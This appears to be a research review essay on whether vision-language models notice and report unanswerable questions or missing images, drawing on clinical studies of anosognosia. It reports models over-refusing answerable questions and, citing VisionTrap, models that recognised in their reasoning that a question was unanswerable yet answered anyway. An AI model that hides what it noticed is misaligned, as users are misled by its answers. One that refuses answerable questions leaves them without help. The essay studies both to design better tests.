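Even a good photograph may not show what the user wants to know. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) introduces VAD-R, a test built from unedited photographs. In its unanswerable questions, the relevant thing is usually too small to make out, hidden behind something else or outside the frame. One Qwen model wrote the questions, and another checked that the photographs didn't answer them. A human reviewer confirmed 93 of the 100 test items they checked.

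In tests by He and Chen, models that received only the photograph and the question rarely declined to answer. Eight open models declined an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable questions, and three commercial ones declined 16.3%. When asked whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image, the open models correctly said no for 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the commercial ones for 94.9%.

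Some of this improvement comes from models rejecting more questions, whether or not they can be answered. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 98.7% of the unanswerable questions but also 61.6% of the answerable ones. GPT-5.4-mini did much better, rejecting 89.4% of the unanswerable questions and 9.9% of the answerable ones. Qwen3.6-27B had the best overall accuracy, at 91.3%, but it had also been used to check the unanswerable questions, so the test favours it.

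GPT-5.4-mini can evidently judge most of these pictures when asked to, but it declined only 11.9% of the unanswerable questions when it just had to answer them. This is consistent with the model noticing the problem and not reporting it, but doesn't establish that, because being asked about the evidence may prompt a comparison the model otherwise never makes. *VisionTrap* (2025) describes a more direct sign of such suppression from preliminary tests, in which models recognised in their written reasoning that a question was unanswerable and then often answered it anyway.

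Models rarely declined unanswerable counting questions. In He and Chen's direct test, no model declined more than 13% of them, whereas Qwen3.6-27B declined 17 of 24 unanswerable questions about where something was. Gemma 4 31B showed the same weakness on counting questions in *OneScene-Bench* when it had no images. Perhaps "how many" suggests too strongly that there is a number to give.

Older benchmarks can overstate how well models recognize unanswerable questions. He and Chen trained a small classifier to predict which questions were unanswerable, without showing it the pictures. It was right 99.8% of the time on the part of a benchmark called MM-UPD where the correct option is missing. Another classifier, which saw only the pictures, reached 99.7% on a set of tables from TUBench, because the makers had blanked out cells in the unanswerable ones. A model could therefore do well on either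 test without comparing the question with the picture.

The kind of missing information also matters. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) turned answerable questions about science and long documents into unanswerable ones. With ordinary prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B declined 1% to 5% of the unanswerable science questions. Yet the researchers had checked the altered questions with models from the same families and kept those the models agreed were unanswerable. Here too, models seem better at judging whether a question can be answered than at declining to answer it.

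Madhusudhan and colleagues used a prompt that pressed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to decline when unsure. It declined 78.5% of the science questions that they rewrote to ask for something unavailable, 43.3% of those where they blurred, darkened or covered the picture, and only 26.2% of those where they masked or cropped out what was needed. It declined 86.4% of the document questions where they hid the relevant page or passage.

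Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that models decline to answer when the gap is obvious from the structure of the input, and otherwise try to use what is left. These figures fit that explanation, but they come from one model and as few as 48 questions per type. The high rate of declining for hidden pages doesn't conflict with how rarely models mention missing images, because nobody pressed them to decline in the missing-image tests.

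Models also decline answerable questions. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on spatial questions about partly hidden objects. Some models often declined them wrongly, while others rarely declined and missed most of the unanswerable cases. No model both declined more than 55% of the unanswerable questions and was right in more than 55% of its refusals.

### Detail too fine for the model

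In most of these tests, "unanswerable" means that a careful person couldn't answer from the picture. But a model may be unable to make out things that a person can. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) studied photographs of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. Sighted people could recognise the soup tins and medicine boxes in the paper's examples despite blur, odd framing and rotation, but models had trouble. If a model correctly said that it couldn't read the label, most benchmarks would still mark it wrong for declining an answerable question.

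*Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds* (2026) distinguishes between what the visible evidence leaves open and what a particular model is unsure about. Improving a model's perception may make it decline to answer less often on the same images. A high rate of declining can therefore reflect either good judgment about the evidence or poor perception.

To test whether a model notices its own limits, the damage to an image has to be matched to that model, since another model or a person might still recognise what it cannot. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) describes a way to do this. The researchers start with a picture that the model recognises reliably, gradually add blur, noise and compression while reducing the resolution, and keep the first version that the model fails to recognise. They use these pictures to find out why models make errors, but the same pictures could show whether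 a model gives a warning when it can no longer recognise the image.

That is difficult when the detail never gets past the vision encoder, as with the mole whose fine detail was lost to compression. The model would need to know that, in general, it can't trust its view of borders on objects this small. Models seem to have little such knowledge. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) found that most of the models it tested misjudged how much their accuracy would fall when a picture was damaged.

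### Why accuracy does not measure awareness

Most work on damaged images measures how far accuracy falls. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) measures this for two models small enough to run on modest hardware, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M. When Erol blurred 100 pictures on which both models had been correct, each model got 97 right. The true drop could be anywhere from zero to seven points, and these pictures were probably easier than most, since both models had already got them right.

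The result suggests that mild blur does little harm. Whether either model registered the blur is a separate question, and accuracy can't answer it.

Erol also sorted the models' errors by type, but only for undamaged pictures. On one set of questions, 20% of Qwen's classified errors were plausible guesses that ignored the picture, compared with 4% of SmolVLM2's. If damage makes models rely more on their language priors, such guesses should become more common as blur increases. Erol had only three errors per model after blurring, too few to check this.

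A model can stay accurate on a damaged image because enough of the image survives. When Lan and colleagues randomly deleted three quarters of the image tokens, the accuracy of LLaVA and Qwen3-VL-4B on POPE fell by only about three points. A model can also stay accurate because it didn't need the image to answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore tracks both whether each answer is correct and whether it stays the same as blur increases. In one example, a Qwen model gives the same correct answer at every level of blur. Judged by accuracy alone, its vision would seem robust, but the model may have been answering from the text.

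Accuracy can also fall because a model detects the damage and declines to answer. Under heavy noise, Gemma 3 scored 13% and LLaVA 74%, but only Gemma 3 output that it couldn't tell.

A test of awareness has to count refusals separately from errors. It also needs to pair each question with both a good picture and a bad one, because a model that always refuses would look perfect if tested only on bad pictures. MM-UPD has a score for this, which *Dr. No* (2026) calls dual accuracy, that gives the model credit only if it answers the solvable version correctly and declines the unsolvable one.

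Scoring questions in pairs can greatly change a model's results. In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B answered 54.8% of questions about road scenes correctly, but succeeded on only 17.4% of matched pairs in which one version lacked the evidence.

The test should also include damaged pictures that still show the answer. A model that reacts only to visible noise would decline to answer questions about those too. The researchers also need to know whether the model could have answered correctly about a damaged picture when required to. Otherwise they can't distinguish a sensible refusal from needless caution.

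Finally, the test should record the reason the model gives. If a model attributes an unreadable sign to darkness when someone is standing in front of it, the user has been warned, but turning on a light won't help. In *VB*, Tripathi (2026) asks models for such reasons, along with a confidence score. He photographed real scenes twice with one small change, such as moving closer to a sign, and asked whether something was visible or readable. He also reworded each question so that the correct answer flipped. Six of the nine models handled the change in wording better than the change in the photograph.

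Tripathi's main score uses only questions with a definite yes or no answer, so it is weak evidence of how models handle questions they should decline. The questions also ask directly about visibility, so a model could do well on them and still not mention that a sign is unreadable when a user asks what it says.

### Files that the system cannot process

None of these benchmarks tests what happens when an image file won't open. Erol's software skipped and logged corrupted and empty files, which is sensible for measuring accuracy but means the models were never given those files.

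To test whether a model notices that an image file has failed, researchers would have to record what the application sent to the model after the failure. If the application dropped the error, the model faced only an ordinary missing image. If the model received the error message and described the photograph anyway, the model is at fault.

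## How do clinicians establish that a patient is unaware of a deficit?

Patients with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. The blindness comes from damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain, most often caused by a stroke. Their pupils still react to light. If a doctor asks what is in the room, a patient may describe people and objects that aren't there. Neurologists call this confabulation, or giving a false account without intending to deceive. If the doctor points out a mistake, the patient may blame poor lighting.

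That excuse dates back at least to the Roman philosopher Seneca. In a letter quoted in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025), he describes a woman who had suddenly gone blind and kept asking her keeper to take her out because the house was dark. The syndrome is named after Gabriel Anton, who described such patients in the 1890s.

To diagnose unawareness of blindness, a doctor has to establish that the patient is blind without relying on what the patient says, then compare the evidence with the patient's own account. Eye charts and brain scans can provide that evidence. One six-year-old boy couldn't read the largest letters on a chart three feet away and often missed when he reached for things, but denied that anything was wrong with his eyes. Because an adult patient talks as if she can see, her relatives may not realise she is blind for days, until she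 walks into the furniture. The collisions suggest that neither her speech nor her movements are guided by knowledge of her blindness, though people who know they have just gone blind also bump into things.

Clinicians had published only 28 cases by 2017, too few for group experiments. Most evidence about causes therefore comes from a much more common condition, in which patients don't acknowledge that they are paralysed.

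### Unawareness of paralysis after a stroke

In 1914 the neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the word anosognosia to describe patients who seemed not to know that one side of their body was paralysed. The paralysis is usually on the left, after damage to the right half of the brain. A patient may say that she can raise her left arm, and some claim to have just raised it when it hasn't moved. Doctors now also use the word for unawareness of many other deficits, including blindness and memory loss.

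Doctors commonly grade unawareness of paralysis by how much prompting a patient needs before acknowledging the paralysis. In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010) used a four-point scale of this kind, named after the neuropsychologist Edoardo Bisiach. They followed 58 people with right-hemisphere strokes and a weak or paralysed left arm, though they could not examine everyone at each stage.

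| Score | When the patient acknowledges the problem | 3 days after the stroke (50 patients) | 1 week (44 patients) | 6 months (19 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | After a general question | 50% | 57% | 89% |
| 1 | After a specific question about the arm | 18% | 25% | 6% |
| 2 | After trying and failing to move it | 14% | 11% | 0% |
| 3 | Never | 18% | 7% | 5% |

Vocat and colleagues counted scores of 2 and 3 as anosognosia. By that criterion, 32% of patients had it at three days, 18% at one week and 5% (a single patient) at six months. Unawareness may be even more common in the first hours. When the researchers later asked patients to describe how their stroke began, only 35% gave an adequate account, although poor memory could explain some of the inadequate ones.

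Estimates of how common anosognosia is depend heavily on the method. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, give a range of 15% to 54.1% after right-hemisphere damage. An interview can make a patient seem less aware or more aware than she is. A patient who knows about her paralysis may not mention it because pain bothers her more, while a patient who has had the same interview several times may have learned which answers the doctor expects.

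Interviews also work poorly for people whose stroke has impaired their language, usually by damaging the left hemisphere. Clinicians can instead use the VATA-M, a test that shows these patients drawings of actions that need both hands or both legs. The patient rates how well she could do each action on a four-point scale, a caregiver rates her too, and the gap between the ratings measures her unawareness. The test also includes impossible actions to catch patients who give implausible answers. Among 33 patients with left-hemisphere damage, 40% showed signs of anosognosia on this test. In the studies that Langer and Bogousslavsky cite, the rates after left-hemisphere strokes were only 0% to 17%, so the use of interviews probably explains some of the apparent difference between the hemispheres.

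### Why a patient might not notice

Babinski suspected that patients overlook their paralysis because they have also lost feeling in the limb. A patient without proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are without looking, may not feel whether an arm has moved or stayed still.

Vocat and colleagues tested proprioception by bending each patient's finger, wrist and elbow and asking which way the joint had moved. Three days after the stroke, patients with worse proprioception tended to have more severe anosognosia (a correlation of 0.62), and no other deficit independently predicted severity. By one week, the independent predictors were disorientation and neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space.

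Loss of feeling isn't enough by itself, though. Eight patients with the worst possible proprioception score acknowledged their paralysis at the first general question. It isn't necessary either, since one patient with anosognosia could still report the movements of his joints. Combinations of deficits mattered more. At three days, 14 of the 18 patients with both severe neglect and severe proprioceptive loss had anosognosia, compared with 8 of the 16 with only one of these problems and 2 of the 14 with neither. These counts add up to half the patients, so they seem to include milder cases than the 32% figure does.

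Langer and Bogousslavsky describe a theory that would explain why the combination is so harmful. In this theory, people don't directly perceive that a sensation is missing and have to infer the loss by observing themselves. Someone who can't feel her left arm and rarely looks to the left has little to observe. But most patients with both anosognosia and neglect still deny their weakness when an examiner holds the arm where they can see it, so lack of evidence can't be the whole explanation.

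A second group of theories concerns how the brain compares intended and actual movement. When someone decides to lift an arm, the brain is thought to predict how the movement will feel and compare this prediction with the sensations that follow. If the two do not match, the person notices that something has gone wrong. This process could fail because the patient no longer forms an intention to move the arm, so the brain makes no prediction for the sensations to contradict, or because the comparison itself is faulty.

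The evidence is mixed on whether patients with anosognosia have lost the intention to move their paralysed limbs. People who try to lift one arm normally tense muscles on both sides of the chest. Vocat and colleagues cite one patient with anosognosia who didn't tense them when he tried to move his paralysed arm, and another whose muscles responded normally when he imagined using both arms.

A drawing experiment suggests that patients with anosognosia still plan movements of a paralysed hand. If healthy people draw a line with one hand and a circle with the other, the line bends into an oval. Garbarini and colleagues asked patients with anosognosia to draw lines with the good hand and circles with the paralysed one. Beccherle and colleagues report that the lines became oval even though the paralysed hand did nothing. Paralysed patients who knew about their condition didn't show this effect.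 The result fits the account in *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors*, in which patients can still plan a movement and predict its result but can't detect that it never happened, so they feel as if they had moved. However, the experiment doesn't show that this detection is at fault, because anyone who believed that her arm worked, for whatever reason, would presumably try to use it.

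More direct evidence of a faulty comparison comes from a test in which patients looked into a mirror and saw the examiner's hand where their own should have been. The hand made a movement that either matched or contradicted an instruction they had just heard. When it contradicted the instruction, patients with anosognosia had a distorted sense of whether the movement was their own. This happened with the healthy hand as well as the paralysed one, so paralysis can't fully explain it.

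Reality monitoring is the ability to tell what one has done or perceived from what one has only imagined. If it fails, a patient might imagine raising her arm and remember having raised it. A blind patient might likewise mistake a mental picture of the room for sight. *The Role of Reality Monitoring in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues, 2010) examines this explanation. The explanation fits the patients who claim to have made movements that never happened, and it fits Vocat and colleagues' finding that nurses saw more confabulation in patients with more severe anosognosia (a correlation of 0.51 at three days). But the unawareness could also cause the confabulation, because a patient who is sure that her arm works has to invent a reason why it stayed on the bed.

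### Why the belief survives correction

Any of these faults could explain why a patient doesn't notice her paralysis at first, but not why she still denies it after the doctor has told her about it and she has watched herself fail to clap. Some researchers therefore propose two faults. The first produces a misleading experience, such as an arm that feels normal. The second impairs the patient's ability to reject a belief that doesn't fit the facts. On this view, the eight patients who had lost all proprioception but knew they were paralysed had only the first fault.

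*Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* (2021) puts this idea in mathematical terms, as a question of how much weight patients give to what they already believe and how much to new evidence. In the simplest version of such a model,

*new belief = old belief + k × (evidence − old belief)*,

where *k* is the uncertainty of the old belief divided by the combined uncertainty of the old belief and the evidence. Suppose a patient rates her ability to clap at 10 out of 10, and a failed attempt suggests that the right number is 0. If *k* is 0.9, her new rating is 1. If she is very sure of her old belief or distrusts the evidence, *k* might be 0.1, and her new rating would be 9. The researchers built a test of how patients revise beliefs about their movements and confirmed, in 26 people with right-hemisphere strokes, that it is sensitive to anosognosia.

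Vocat and colleagues asked patients to rate their performance on tasks involving the paralysed arm, both before and just after trying them. Three days after the stroke, patients overrated their performance by an average of 2.7 points out of 10 before trying and 2.2 points just after, so the failed attempt removed only about a fifth of the error.

If patients had a general problem with evaluating beliefs, it should also affect their beliefs about other topics. Langer and Bogousslavsky describe a word-guessing task in which patients with anosognosia kept their wrong answers even when new clues contradicted them. But Vocat and colleagues found no link between anosognosia and how accurately patients judged their own performance at listing words. The two-fault theory is compatible with both results, because a patient who is bad at correcting beliefs will still be right about abilities that never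 gave her a misleading experience. However, a theory that can fit either result is harder to refute.

The psychiatrist Edwin Weinstein and the psychologist Robert Kahn proposed in the 1950s that patients deny their paralysis to protect themselves from distress. They interviewed relatives about what the patients had been like before the stroke. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, they found that people with anosognosia had more often coped with problems by denying them. The relatives already knew about the denial when they were interviewed, which may have biased their memories.

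Several findings give reason to doubt that motivation is the main cause. Paralysis from damage to nerves outside the brain can be just as distressing, yet it almost never comes with anosognosia. Stimulating the balance organs of the inner ear can briefly stop the denial, which is hard to explain if the patient is protecting herself from bad news. Vocat and colleagues also found no relation between anosognosia and optimism or mood, though patients who deny that an arm is paralysed might also deny being unhappy on a questionnaire.

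Langer and Bogousslavsky think the main argument against this theory is that anosognosia is rare in people paralysed on the right side, who have just as much reason to deny their paralysis. The VATA-M results weaken that argument by suggesting that many such cases go unrecorded.

### Evidence that some patients know more than they say

Clinicians have often seen patients deny their paralysis yet stay in bed or ask for help when they want to walk. In *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011) studied this behaviour experimentally in 12 paralysed patients with anosognosia and 12 without.

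The researchers showed each patient five large objects, such as a tea tray with six glasses, and asked how many hands they would need to lift each one and hold it level. The patients with anosognosia said they would use both. The patients then picked up the objects. Someone using two hands puts the right hand at the right end of the tray, but someone using only the right hand has to hold the tray near the middle or it will tip. The researchers measured where each patient placed the hand, with 0% as the right end of the object and 50% as the middle. They counted an average of more than 25% as a sign of implicit awareness, meaning knowledge that affects what patients do but not what they say.

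In a second task, patients tried five actions that need two hands, such as tying a knot, and said before, during and after each attempt how well they could do it. For each action, they scored three points if they realised the problem when asked to do it, two if they realised while trying, one if they realised after failing, and none if they never did.

| Patients | Number | Average grasp position | Awareness when trying to act (out of 15) |
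|---|---|---|---|
| Anosognosia, hand shifted towards the middle | 5 | 25% to 40% | 3 to 4 |
| Anosognosia, hand shifted mainly for the longest objects | 5 | 9% to 20% | 1 to 8 |
| Anosognosia, hand always at the right end | 2 | 0% | 9 and 14 |
| Aware of the paralysis, with neglect | 5 | 43% to 50% | Not applicable |

Scores on the two tasks were negatively correlated across all 12 patients (−0.68). Patients who adapted their grasp rarely admitted a problem when they tried to tie a knot, while the two who never adapted it scored highest for admitting one. Moro and colleagues conclude that the tasks measure different abilities.

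The numbers of patients in each category are less informative than this pattern. Moro and colleagues report that three patients had "emergent" awareness, meaning awareness that appears when the patient tries to act, but they defined it as a score in the top quarter of the group of 12, so the count of three follows from the definition. One patient's average, 25.18%, was also close to the threshold for implicit awareness.

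Patients may not need to know they are paralysed to adapt their grasp. The five patients who shifted their hands were between 43 and 177 days past their strokes, while the two who never did were only 22 and 33 days past theirs. Some patients might have learned from weeks of dropping trays to hold things nearer the middle.

Another patient showed the reverse of implicit awareness. In the interview he acknowledged nearly all of his paralysis, but in the lifting task he said he would use both hands and placed his right hand as if for a two-handed lift. If the doctors had only interviewed him, they would have thought he understood his condition.

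Other researchers have used reaction times to look for hidden knowledge of a deficit. Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, tested 14 paralysed patients, seven of whom had anosognosia. The patients heard short sentences with missing endings and had to hold back the word that came to mind automatically. Some sentences concerned disability, some concerned other unpleasant subjects and some were neutral. Compared with the aware patients, those with anosognosia slowed down more on the disability sentences than on the other unpleasant ones. Yet they said the disability sentences had nothing to do with them. Six of the seven showed this pattern individually.

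The comparison with other unpleasant sentences rules out a general reaction to bad news. But patients may find the topic of paralysis distracting just because doctors and relatives keep bringing it up. Even if the delay reflects knowledge of the paralysis, it doesn't show that the patient is pushing that knowledge away. The researchers themselves suggest that information about the limb still affects the patient's responses but no longer reaches the insula, a part of the brain that would turn it into conscious awareness of her body.

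### Asking from another point of view

A patient's answer can also depend on how the question is asked. Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, asked 64 paralysed stroke patients how well they could perform tasks that need two hands, such as tying a knot, and then how well the examiner could perform them if he were in the patient's condition. Some patients overrated their own ability but not the examiner's.

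*Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (2022) provides the clearest group result. It compared 17 patients with anosognosia and 17 without. Those with anosognosia showed more awareness of their own paralysis when questions were asked from a third-person point of view, while the point of view made no significant difference for the others. A second experiment asked about the abilities of a stooge posing as another patient. The point of view made no difference in either group, so third-person questions don't simply make patients more cautious about everyone's abilities.

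Supporters of motivated denial can argue that admitting the paralysis hurts less when the question is about someone else. A less dramatic explanation is that a question about "you" may lead a patient to consider how her arm feels, while a question about someone in her condition may lead her to reason from what the doctors have told her. Both explanations imply that the patient has information that her usual answer leaves out, but they give different reasons for the omission.

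Beccherle and colleagues also list a test in which the examiner pretends to inject something into the patient's arm and sees whether she then reports that the arm doesn't move. A patient who was denying the paralysis to avoid distress should find it easier to admit if she can attribute it to a temporary effect of the injection. But a suggestible patient might give the same answer.

Video lets patients see their failure from the outside. In *Another perspective on anosognosia* (Besharati, Kopelman and colleagues, 2015), a patient with severe anosognosia soon after a stroke regained awareness after watching a recording of herself, and she remained aware. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* describes two more patients who regained awareness this way, one 15 days after the stroke and the other 89 days after.

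Three successful cases can't show how often video works, and many patients recover in the first weeks anyway. The patient at 89 days is the most persuasive case, because a coincidental recovery is less likely so late. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (2025) found improvements with video and with exercises that confront patients with their errors, but very uneven results from treatments in general.

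The video results also differ in kind from the lifting and reaction-time results. A patient who adapts her grasp may already have the relevant information, whereas one who watches a video receives new evidence. If she then changes her mind, this shows that she can still recognise paralysis when she sees it, but not that she knew about it all along.

### Other gaps between ability and report

Blindsight is close to the reverse of Anton syndrome. After damage to the main visual area of the brain, a patient may say that she sees nothing in part of her visual field. If a researcher makes her guess where a light is or which way it is moving, she may do much better than chance. Her brain is therefore using visual information that she says she doesn't have. Some researchers argue that such patients do have faint vision but are reluctant to call it seeing. Forced guesses help because they measure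 how well a patient can tell two things apart without asking her to decide whether she "sees" them.

People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have lost some or all of their sight, often through eye disease, and see vivid patterns, faces or figures that the brain supplies in place of the missing input. They usually know that the images aren't real, even if the first ones fool them. So if patients with Anton syndrome also see such images, the images alone can't explain why these patients believe they are real. This supports the idea of a second fault, in how patients check or evaluate beliefs.

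Patients with anosodiaphoria admit that they are paralysed but don't seem to mind. Vocat and colleagues observed it in 44% of patients three days after the stroke, 36% at one week and 21% at six months, and it outlasted anosognosia in their sample. A doctor who expects a newly paralysed person to be upset could easily mistake this calm for unawareness. Scores on the Bisiach scale may also partly reflect indifference rather than unawareness, because a patient who doesn't care about her arm has little reason to mention it until someone asks.

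Patients' reports that they can't see can also be unreliable. People with functional visual loss say that they can't see, or can see very little, but no damage to the eye or brain explains this and indirect tests show that their vision works. For example, their eyes may follow moving stripes or their own reflection in a tilting mirror. Most aren't pretending, although doctors can find it hard to rule that out. Langer and Bogousslavsky make a similar comparison for movement, describing people with "hysterical paralysis" (an older name for functional paralysis) as unaware of an ability and people with anosognosia as unaware of a disability.

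### Different faults behind the same denial

Marcel and colleagues found that patients who gave similar answers in a standard interview could have different problems. Some didn't notice when a movement failed, while others noticed but soon forgot and seemed unable to update what they believed about their bodies. Reminding patients of earlier failures might help the second group, but the first group would have to take the doctor's word for failures they had never noticed.

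Awareness of one deficit is also weak evidence of awareness of another. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* (2023) describes a study of 57 people with right-hemisphere strokes. Ten knew about their weakness but not their neglect, and two showed the opposite pattern. A single faulty self-monitoring system would not easily produce both patterns.

Similar variety exists in Alzheimer's disease. Bertrand, Fischer and Mograbi (2020), in *Response*, suggest that some patients fail to detect the mismatch between how they expected to perform and how they did. Others may, because of apathy, have little emotional response to their mistakes, and so don't take those mistakes into account when they judge their abilities.

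Garcia-Cordero, Sedeño and colleagues (2019), in *Explicit and implicit monitoring in neurodegeneration and stroke*, measured awareness by what people said and how they bet. Their 75 participants had Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia, a stroke affecting the frontal lobe and insula, or no neurological illness. They picked the largest of nine circles, and the researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone would be right about 75% of the time. After some choices, participants rated their confidence on a slider, and after others, they could either bet three points that they were right or take one point without betting.

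People with Alzheimer's disease, stroke or frontotemporal dementia all bet too often. The Alzheimer's group was also overconfident on the slider, but the other two groups' average confidence was close to normal. Garcia-Cordero and colleagues conclude that the stroke and frontotemporal dementia groups had trouble turning what they knew about themselves into suitable bets.

Betting is an imperfect measure of awareness. If someone has a probability *p* of being right, a bet earns 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3 points on average, which is more than the 1 point from the safe option whenever *p* is above two thirds. Someone who is right 75% of the time and always bets therefore earns 1.5 points per trial, compared with 1 point for never betting. Frequent betting could reflect a taste for risk or a sensible rule of thumb. Average confidence has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show whether people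 were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

A patient may admit to a deficit without believing they have it. Langer and Bogousslavsky describe a woman with a paralysed left side who told her doctors, after they had confronted her repeatedly, "Since you say you think I'm paralyzed I believe I am." When they asked soon afterwards whether she really believed it, she said no.

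Unawareness therefore covers several conditions, and a denial alone doesn't identify the cause. A patient who says her arm is fine may have no feeling in it, may have forgotten this morning's failed attempt to lift it, or may have information about the paralysis that affects her actions but not her answers. To tell these apart, clinicians have to vary the question and the evidence and watch what she does. The same problem arises when a model describes an image it was never given.

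## Which tests separate missing monitoring from suppressed reporting?

Researchers can't copy the clinicians' experiments directly because a model has no hands. But unlike clinicians, they can ask the same question hundreds of times, with a photograph and with a black frame, without the model remembering earlier attempts. They can also change the model's internal values while it answers and see how this affects the reply.

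The clinical work suggests most of the tests in the table below. An ordinary question about a picture resembles a doctor's opening question, a forced choice resembles the specific question about the arm, and a second look resembles showing a patient a video of herself. The predictions apply to a black frame or a missing image, but researchers also have to run every test on real photographs.

| Test | If monitoring is missing | If reporting is suppressed |
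|---|---|---|
| Free answer to an ordinary question | A confident description of something that isn't there | The same description, perhaps with a hint of the problem, such as a vaguer answer or a remark in the written reasoning |
| Forced choice: "was an image supplied?" | Much the same answers with and without an image | Correct answers in both cases |
| Permission to abstain | No more warnings than before, or more warnings on bad and good images alike | Many more warnings on bad images and few on good ones |
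| Second look at its own answer | The model defends its description, or revises it just as often when the image was real | The model withdraws its descriptions of bad images and keeps the others |
| Internal probe | Can succeed, because a model may carry a trace that it doesn't use | Should succeed |
| Intervention on the probed signal | Warnings stay the same, or change without regard to the image | Strengthening the signal makes the model answer that a good image is blank, at least in a forced choice |

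For a black frame, the forced-choice question needs different wording, such as "does the image show anything?", because a model that answers "yes" when asked whether an image was supplied is correct.

A model's free answer can't distinguish missing monitoring from suppressed reporting, since both predict a confident description. A successful probe can't either, because it shows only that the model registered the information. A failed probe would be more informative, because a model can't suppress information it doesn't have, though the information might still be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

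A model may both monitor its input weakly and suppress reports of what it detects, so researchers need to measure the two separately.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory makes this separation for any judgment based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint light appeared. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of judging whether a defendant is guilty. Suppose a model gives every image an internal score for how blank it seems. Blank images score higher on average than real ones, but their scores overlap. The model reports a blank image whenever the score passes a threshold.

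Let *H* be the share of blank images that the model reports as blank, and *F* the share of real images that it reports as blank. Then

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*.

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.01) is about −2.33. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average scores of blank and real images, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages. A model with a high *c* needs strong evidence before it reports anything.

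A *d′* of 0 means the model can't tell the two kinds of image apart. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which uses these measures to test whether models can recognise individual animals, calls a *d′* of 1 moderate and 2 strong. With equal numbers of each kind of image and a neutral threshold, these values correspond to 69% and 84% correct.

Here are two invented models:

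| Model and question | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, ordinary question | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1.80 | 1.43 |
| Model A, invited to report problems | 0.69 | 0.10 | 1.78 | 0.39 |
| Model B, ordinary question | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 2.19 |

For model A's ordinary answers, *z*(0.30) is −0.524 and *z*(0.01) is −2.326, so *d′* is −0.524 + 2.326 ≈ 1.80 and *c* is half of 2.850, or about 1.43. The invitation more than doubles the warnings on blank images but leaves *d′* almost unchanged. This points to suppressed reporting, because model A evidently distinguished blank images from real ones just as well before the invitation but had a higher threshold for reporting a blank one.

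Model B almost never warns, and its few warnings are barely more common on blank images than on others. Suppose an invitation raises its *H* to 0.30 and its *F* to 0.20. The model now warns fifteen times as often on blank images, but its *d′* is still only 0.32. The invitation has produced more warnings without making them more accurate, which points to missing monitoring.

Before the invitation, model B's sensitivity is very hard to measure. A test with 100 real images can't distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.01 from one of 0.001, but *d′* would be 1.04 at the lower rate. Invitations and forced choices are useful partly because they produce enough reports to estimate sensitivity in a model that rarely reports blanks. If a model never reports a real image as blank, *z*(0) is minus infinity and the formula gives no finite *d′*. The usual correction calculates the rate for *x* reports on *n*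 images as (*x* + 0.5) ÷ (*n* + 1).

The formulas also assume that the scores of blank and real images are equally spread out, which is doubtful here because photographs vary much more than black frames. When the spreads differ, moving the threshold can change the calculated *d′* even if the model's ability to tell the images apart stays the same, so small changes in *d′* are weak evidence that this ability has changed.

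### Why real images belong in the test

If model A's false alarms had risen to 0.50 after the invitation, the same 69% rate of correct warnings would have meant a *d′* of only 0.50. A test with only bad images can't distinguish these outcomes.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on pictures paired with instructions that contained a hidden flaw, such as a request to pick up a frying pan that wasn't there. OpenAI's o3 pointed out the flaw in 31% of its free answers, but it was right 83% of the time when asked about the flaw directly. In another test, the models could ask a clarifying question instead of answering. InternVL2.5-8B's success rate rose from 7% to 80%, but it asked a question about 91% of the items. Every item was flawed, so it might have questioned ordinary requests just as often. o3 asked about only 14% of the items, and its overall score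 rose by about one point, although nearly all its questions were relevant. A model can therefore be good at answering direct questions about a flaw and still not raise the flaw when allowed to.

The direct questions are also biased. One category asked whether an object was present when it was always absent, so the right answer was always "no". In another, the page always contained a contradiction, so the right answer was always "yes". Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 96% on absent objects and 3% on contradictions, roughly what a model would score by nearly always answering "no". That habit can't explain the results of o3, which scored 96% on absent objects and 75% on contradictions.

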